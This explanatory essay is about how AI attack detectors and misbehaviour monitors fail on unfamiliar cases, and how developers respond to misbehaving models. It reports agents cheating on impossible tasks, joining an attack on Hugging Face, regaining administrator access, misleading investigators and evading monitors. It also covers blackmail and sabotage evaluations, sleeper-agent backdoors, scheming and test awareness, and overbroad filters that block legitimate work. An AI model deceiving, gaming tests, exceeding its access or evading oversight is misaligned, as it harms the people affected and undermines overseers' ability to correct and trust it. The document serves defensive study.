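If the harmless and malicious samples come from different periods, a detector may learn to recognise the period instead of the attack. AI defenders could easily make this mistake by combining a new attack with an old public collection of chats. Retraining doesn't solve everything. Weekly retraining worked well as jailbreaks drifted in *JailbreaksOverTime*, but *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the Android study, found that malware detectors may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining.

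### How far AI detectors fall on unfamiliar attacks

Several recent studies have tested AI detectors on kinds of attack missing from their training data. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) withheld three types of prompt injection, including attacks with encoded instructions. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, and repeatedly trained a detector on 17 of them and tested it on the other. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) withheld one type of jailbreak at a time.

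In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor for model misbehaviour to recognise insecure code, then tested it on specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in its task instead of doing the task. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared how ten publicly downloadable guards performed on public test prompts and on 145 new ones.

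The table shows Young's result for the guard with the best overall accuracy. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless item, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Study | Unfamiliar material | Result on familiar material | Result on unfamiliar material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akhi | Three types of prompt injection | 100% accuracy | 75.5% accuracy |
| Fomin | One dataset at a time | AUC of 0.996 to 0.999 | AUC of 0.829 to 0.920 |
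| Yang and colleagues | Specification gaming in code | 0% missed | 86% missed |
| Young | 145 new prompts | 91.0% accuracy | 33.8% accuracy |
| Hawkins and colleagues | One type of jailbreak at a time | 1.7% missed | 0% to 8% missed |

Akhi's score of 75.5% is only 9.5 points above the 66% that a rule flagging everything would have scored, since two-thirds of the test prompts were attacks. In a repeat of the experiment, the detector caught every attack of the types in its training data but only 18% of the encoded ones. Neither a larger model nor more examples of the familiar types consistently helped.

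Fomin offers a partial explanation. A simple classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset often revealed whether a prompt was an attack. However, removing the shortcuts Fomin identified barely changed the detector's performance, and Fomin does not claim that they caused the gap. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments on detectors that read a model's internal activity, and found that these detectors had learned trigger words and instruction patterns instead of harmfulness.

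Hawkins and colleagues got much better results, but their test was easier. Three of the five types they withheld belonged to one group, so the training data still included types similar to each of those three. The detector did worst on appeals to ethics, the type least like the others. The team also sorted many of the jailbreaks by type using classifiers that made some mistakes, so a few examples of each withheld type probably stayed in the training data. A defender learns little from withholding a type unless it differs substantially from the attacks that remain in the training data.

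Young's test probably erred in the other direction. Many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business or research, so they may have been harder as well as newer. Young suspects that the guards had already seen some of the public prompts in training, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The result also varied widely between guards, and one from IBM lost only 6.5 points.

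Monitors sometimes work on material they weren't trained on. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the intended task. They trained a monitor on five of six sources at a time and tested it on the sixth. Training improved the monitor's average performance on five of the six withheld sources. According to *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a detector trained on either flattery or needlessly long answers can detect both, but detecting cheating on code requires training on examples of it.

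Defenders therefore have some reason to expect transfer between closely related kinds of misconduct, but they should not count on it for distant ones. Training can even make a monitor worse at catching some kinds. Yang and colleagues' monitor missed 49% of specification gaming before any training and 70% after training on the full range of misbehaviour they had collected.

Quan and colleagues also tested general-purpose models as monitors without training them for the job. The four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on long transcripts of agents using tools than on other material. Overfitting to a caught case can't explain this gap, because the models weren't trained on one. The transcripts differed from the other material in length, subject and format, so the cause is unclear. Still, a company that wants to monitor agents should test its monitor on agent transcripts.

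### What a defender can test with one true case

One real attack can show very little about how many attacks a detector will catch. If the defender keeps that attack out of training, even a detector that catches only 5% of attacks would catch it one time in 20.

A defender with only one family can't withhold a whole family from training, but can withhold one way of making variants. The company in the example could generate some variants that change the tool, keep them out of training, and see whether the detector catches them. This would have exposed the Tidybird shortcut. It would not show how the detector handles an unrelated attack, because all the variants come from one incident. The altered strategies in RapidResponseBench have a similar limit, since the defence's own designers chose the alterations. Any older cases found by searching stored records are better tests, because nobody generated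 them from the caught one.

Splitting by date also needs more than one attack. With only one, a defender can keep an unchanged copy of the detector and test it on the next real case before anyone retrains it. This gives no immediate answer, but after five or ten cases the defender will have a record of how often the detector recognised a new attack. A date split can measure false positives immediately. The defender can set the threshold on last month's harmless traffic and count the alarms on this month's.

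People who have not seen the defence can write more varied attacks than a generator that starts from the original text. They should receive a description of what the attacker achieved, but not the transcript or the detector. If the detector catches most of their attacks, it probably doesn't depend on the wording of the original attack. They may still share assumptions that a real attacker would not, especially if they all work for the same company. They will also produce few examples, so the measured detection rate will be imprecise. Even with Young's 145 prompts, the margin of error was about eight percentage points either way.

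Only the test on ordinary traffic works as well with one caught attack as with a thousand, because it needs no attacks. If a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless items, the defender can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 0.1%, provided that the items resemble what the detector will face. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) show how much this resemblance matters. They set one jailbreak detector to flag 5% of a tidy collection of harmless instructions. On prompts from real users, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which language model it was protecting.

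The most useful harmless items resemble the caught case, like the agent that deleted holiday photographs with Tidybird. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses a public set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. Format matters as well as wording. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that changing the structure of prompts mainly causes false positives, because detectors have learned to associate certain surface forms with attacks.

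All these tests assume that the defender knows what the caught case is an example of. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack the examples needed to test a deception detector, because they can't confidently label cases as deceptive or honest. If investigators haven't settled whether a model deceived its user or made a mistake, a detector could score well on variants of the incident and still not detect deception.

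### When a rule is too broad

A defender who worries only about missing the next attack may end up with a rule that blocks legitimate work. In Akhi's experiment, a detector missed most of the encoded attacks, and Akhi then added just 24 examples of two withheld types to its training data. Detection of attacks in unfamiliar encodings rose from 23% to 96%. But the detector had also learned to treat encoding itself as an attack, and the share of harmless encoded prompts it passed fell from 92% to 9%.

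Akhi also tested the detector on attacks built from templates that were not used in the 24 examples. The detector caught all of them, so a test on new attacks alone would have missed the problem. The training data contained no harmless encoded prompts, a gap that Sangfor's harmless variants are meant to fill.

Yang and colleagues found the same problem in a monitor they trained on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It caught nearly all misbehaviour of almost every type, but it also flagged 64% to 93% of harmless responses. Fomin tested several prompts that ask a language model to judge whether a text contains an attack. One prompt, which told the model to act as a security analyst, caught 93% of injections hidden in outside content but also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

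No company could run an email assistant with that filter. A milder filter can do harm for longer because it is easier to tolerate. Programmers often paste encoded data into a chat for good reasons, and security staff have to discuss attacks to stop them. If the filter blocks these users, some will complain, but others may switch to a product with weaker safeguards, and the developer may never learn why. Inside a company, staff also learn to ignore a monitor that keeps raising false alarms.

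### Why a narrow rule can be the right first step

A rule that blocks only the caught attack and very close copies is overfitted by design. It can still be useful for a few days or weeks while the defender builds something better. Brumley and colleagues similarly suggest deploying narrow signatures first. The defender can check a narrow rule against a lot of ordinary traffic within hours, whereas a broad rule needs much more testing, and a mistake in it affects far more people.

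A separate rule also leaves the existing detector unchanged. Tehabsim and colleagues instead added examples of one attack to the reference data that a detector compares prompts with. When the detector was protecting Llama-3, this raised detection of that attack from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the 11 other kinds of attack fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, detection of the target attack itself fell from 44% to 32%, and average detection of the others fell from 47% to under 10%. A defender who retrains on the caught case could weaken protection against attacks that the old detector handled well.

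The main danger of a narrow rule is that people mistake it for a solution, as OpenAI did with its fixes of July 5 and 6. Temporary rules also tend to become permanent, because people forget why they exist and nobody wants to be responsible for removing one. Each rule should therefore have an expiry date and a named person who must renew or replace it. The replacement should catch attacks by people who have not seen it and let through harmless items that resemble the caught case.

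A narrow rule is not enough if a single missed variant could do severe damage. It then makes more sense for the defender to block the whole activity briefly, or switch off the affected service, while building and testing a more precise rule, even though this disrupts legitimate users.

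## Should the model itself be retrained or withdrawn?

A detection rule does not change the attacker. When the attacker is a developer's own model, the developer has options that malware analysts lack. The developer can put a guard around the model, retrain it, restrict its access, or stop using it.

### What one copy reveals about the others

A developer may run thousands of copies of a model at once, all with the same weights. If one copy attacks something, any other copy would have had about the same chance of doing so in the same situation. Replacing that copy with a fresh one therefore doesn't reduce the risk, whereas replacing a dishonest employee can, because other people may be honest. Even rare behaviour will recur if the model is used enough. If a model does something harmful in one run out of 100,000 and customers start a million runs a day, it will happen about ten times a day.

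But an agent's situation greatly affects what it does. Only a small share of OpenAI's agents used the message board in July, and most of those that looked for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks. As the attack on Hugging Face grew, 533 agents were active on the board, and METR found that over 90% of them quickly joined in. An agent with a solvable task might never have looked for the board.

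The agents on the board didn't all act alike, either. OpenAI quotes one that read about the attack and reasoned, "clearly unethical. We won't." A developer that saw only that transcript would have thought well of the model.

A caught case is also weaker evidence about related models. The separate model that regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems on July 19 came from the same family as Astra, the company's next major release. OpenAI points out that the two had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour, and says that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. Even so, the July 19 case was a good reason to test Astra for the same behaviour.

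A model may be a poor reviewer of its own copies. Because they share weights, the reviewer may have the same blind spots as the agent it is reviewing, or may cover for it. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled it when analysing an attack that involved other copies of Sol. A different model, preferably from another developer, would be a safer reviewer.

### The case for each response

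The best argument for an outside guard is speed. A developer can add one within days, test it on ordinary traffic and remove it if it causes trouble, all without changing the model. After the July incident, OpenAI took some of the recorded runs and tried its auto-review system on them, in which a second model checks any action that needs extra permissions. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

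A guard has to work every time, though, because the model behind it is as inclined to misbehave as before. It also costs money and delays or blocks some legitimate work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a "significant compute cost" for monitoring customers' use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's production set-up also includes instructions to the model, so the hundredfold reduction measured with it is not purely the effect of a guard. A model set on subversion could ignore those instructions.

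Retraining is the only response that might remove the model's inclination to attack. If it worked, it would help everywhere the model runs, including places where somebody has forgotten to install a guard or has switched it off, as OpenAI did for its July tests. But retraining takes time, can damage other abilities, and may only hide the problem.

A developer can restrict access to a model so that it keeps working only where it is likely to do little harm. After July, OpenAI let research projects resume one at a time, with conditions on network access, prompts and monitoring. It also required Astra to pass alignment tests and go through a period of limited use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. The drawback is that some people are refused access or have to wait. Restricting customers alone would not have prevented the July attack, which came from inside OpenAI's own testing.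 A developer therefore has to restrict what the model can reach as well as who can use it.

Withdrawal makes most sense when another incident could be severe and the developer neither understands the first one nor has a guard it trusts. It is the only response that works without some understanding of the model. The developer loses the model's work and also loses evidence, because investigators can't rerun a model that nobody is allowed to use. OpenAI told METR that even its own researchers could not query the research model behind most of the attack. But OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage, so a later investigation is still possible.

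*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes many options between doing nothing and stopping deployment, in reply to the objection that no developer would withdraw a valuable model, however strong the evidence. A developer could accept slower work in exchange for closer monitoring, or give its safety team more staff and computing power. Even a company in a race has a selfish reason to act, because a model that sabotages research slows the company down. This argument is persuasive for modest measures but less so for long shutdowns, especially if the model's misconduct harms outsiders and not the company's own research.

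It is usually better to guard, restrict or withdraw the model first, keep a copy of the original weights, and retrain once investigators have some evidence about why it acted. A developer can lift a restriction or restart a model fairly easily, but hasty retraining may remove the symptom that investigators needed to study.

### Does training remove the behaviour?

*Sleeper Agents* is a well-known warning from 2024. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to pursue a harmful aim when a particular trigger appeared, such as a date in the prompt, and to behave normally otherwise. They then tried to remove the hidden behaviour with standard safety training.

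*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden behaviour could survive all three training methods tested. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The third was adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they seemed safe in tests but still had the hidden behaviour.

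Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained the behaviour into their models, so their study provides little evidence of how often ordinary training produces anything similar. It is still relevant to a developer who has caught one case, because training the model to behave well in that case may teach it to behave well only in similar cases.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence. It describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from blackmailing people in tests, a behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into them. Anthropic first generated scenarios much like the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model refrained from misconduct. The average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

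The rate fell to about 3% when the transcripts also included good reasoning about why the bad action was wrong. But training directly on scenarios like the tests did not improve the model's results on a separate, broader set of alignment measures. A developer who trained this way would have a model that looked safer on the original test but was about as likely to misbehave elsewhere, and would have lost a useful warning sign.

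A less direct method worked better. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice. The model takes no action in these conversations, so they are quite unlike the tests. But training on them matched the best result from the test-like scenarios with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on the broader assessment. Nearly all the benefit depended on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its conduct. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

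Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training instead. The two models differ in other ways, so the training may not account for the whole gap.

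Kutasov and colleagues still consider narrow training sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one specific jailbreak, but they think the blackmail had a broader cause. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tools, so the model had learned little about how to behave as an agent. Adding descriptions of tools to the training chats helped, even though the model never needed to use the tools. A developer that had looked only at the blackmail would probably have missed this gap in the training.

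Broader training may also leave other faults in place. Anthropic later reported four more kinds of failure in other simulated settings: agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached someone acting on a human's behalf.

### Training against scheming

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, tried a method based on principles. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. The researchers measured scheming by counting covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

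Researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short list of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and require the model to treat doubtful actions as forbidden and to report violations. The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Other researchers had built these evaluations independently, using different methods, so the models could not do well just by remembering their training scenarios.

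| Test | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions in the independent environments | o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions in the independent environments | o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations resembling real use | Not specified | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The first two results are impressive, since many detectors do far worse on material unlike their training data. The third result, from the test closest to ordinary use, is a much smaller improvement. OpenAI does not fully understand why it was smaller, and it measured deception differently in that test, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Some rare but serious failures also remained after the training.

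The models' awareness of being tested may explain part of the difference. After the training, they reasoned more often that they were in a test. When the researchers edited the models' chains of thought, covert actions became more common if this reasoning was removed and rarer if it was added. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore come from recognising tests, and that part would not carry over to real work, though it is unclear how large it is. Ordinary training unrelated to scheming also increased this awareness, so a developer can't avoid the problem just by leaving out the anti-scheming training.

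More generally, penalising a model for whatever a monitor catches can teach it to conceal the behaviour instead of giving it up.

### What happened with Astra

After the July incident, OpenAI planned training that went beyond telling models not to attack Hugging Face. It wanted to reward them for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions, and keep them within their original task even when they found new tools or exposed passwords. When it published the plan in August, it was already building many of these changes into its next models. Astra came out on September 3.

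In one test of Astra, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and hid a second answer in the testing software, where a model could find it only by cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get that answer in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. The AI news site Transformer points out that this test essentially recreated the conditions of the July incident. In another test, the share of agents that followed improper instructions on a message board fell from 52% to zero.

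The improvement was smaller in less familiar settings. According to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, misconduct fell only two- to threefold in realistic work environments. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol, but nearly the same number of minor ones. The post also cites a UK AISI test in which Astra took malicious actions up to 12% of the time when it was unclear whether the task allowed internet access.

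According to the post, this suggests that OpenAI suppressed the caught behaviours one by one without fixing their cause. That is plausible, and Kutasov and colleagues saw the same pattern after narrow training. But Astra also improved in the less familiar settings, so its training had some wider effect.

The post also suggests that Astra scored zero because it recognised the test. In at least half of its runs, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. But Sol did so in almost all of its runs and still tried to cheat in most of them, so thinking about the grader can't be the whole explanation. Astra may have learned to draw a different conclusion from the same suspicion that it was being tested, which is harder to rule out.

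OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its chain of thought, and can sometimes evade monitors when told to. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI ordered the model to evade monitors, so they don't show that Astra hides misconduct of its own accord, but they do make a clean record less reassuring. A developer that retrains a model should therefore judge the result mainly by the tests least like the caught case, and keep some of those tests out of all training.

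### What developers promised and what they did

According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, committed the company to pausing development of any model that reached a "Critical" level of risk, to work out further safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra presented such a risk in cybersecurity and disclosed a two-week pause in some training. Fortune calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

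That promise depended on what a model could do, not on whether anyone had caught it misbehaving. It is hard to tell how much each contributed to OpenAI's decision to pause training. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its *Path to Astra* says that it paused training after the incident to strengthen its infrastructure, monitoring and alignment training. The pause is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if it caught a less capable model doing something similar.

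OpenAI also shut down the research model behind most of the attack, a model it had never intended to sell. It kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which is defensible because customers use Sol with its safeguards on. But the company has not yet shown that it would withdraw a profitable model after catching an attack like this.

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its capacity to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back this commitment in February 2026, five months before it discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Its own incidents make that claim hard to accept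 without qualification. Anthropic responded to them largely by changing its testing and monitoring. It had suspended Fable 5 in June because of US export controls, not because the model had attacked anyone.

OpenAI has since promised something closer to a rule about misconduct. Its August technical report describes thresholds for responding to misalignment during training. Depending on the severity, the company would contain the model immediately, correct it during the current run, or make changes before the next one. The report doesn't specify which behaviour would trigger which response. Outsiders could hold a developer to such a rule more easily if it stated which behaviour would lead to a model's withdrawal and who could approve its return.
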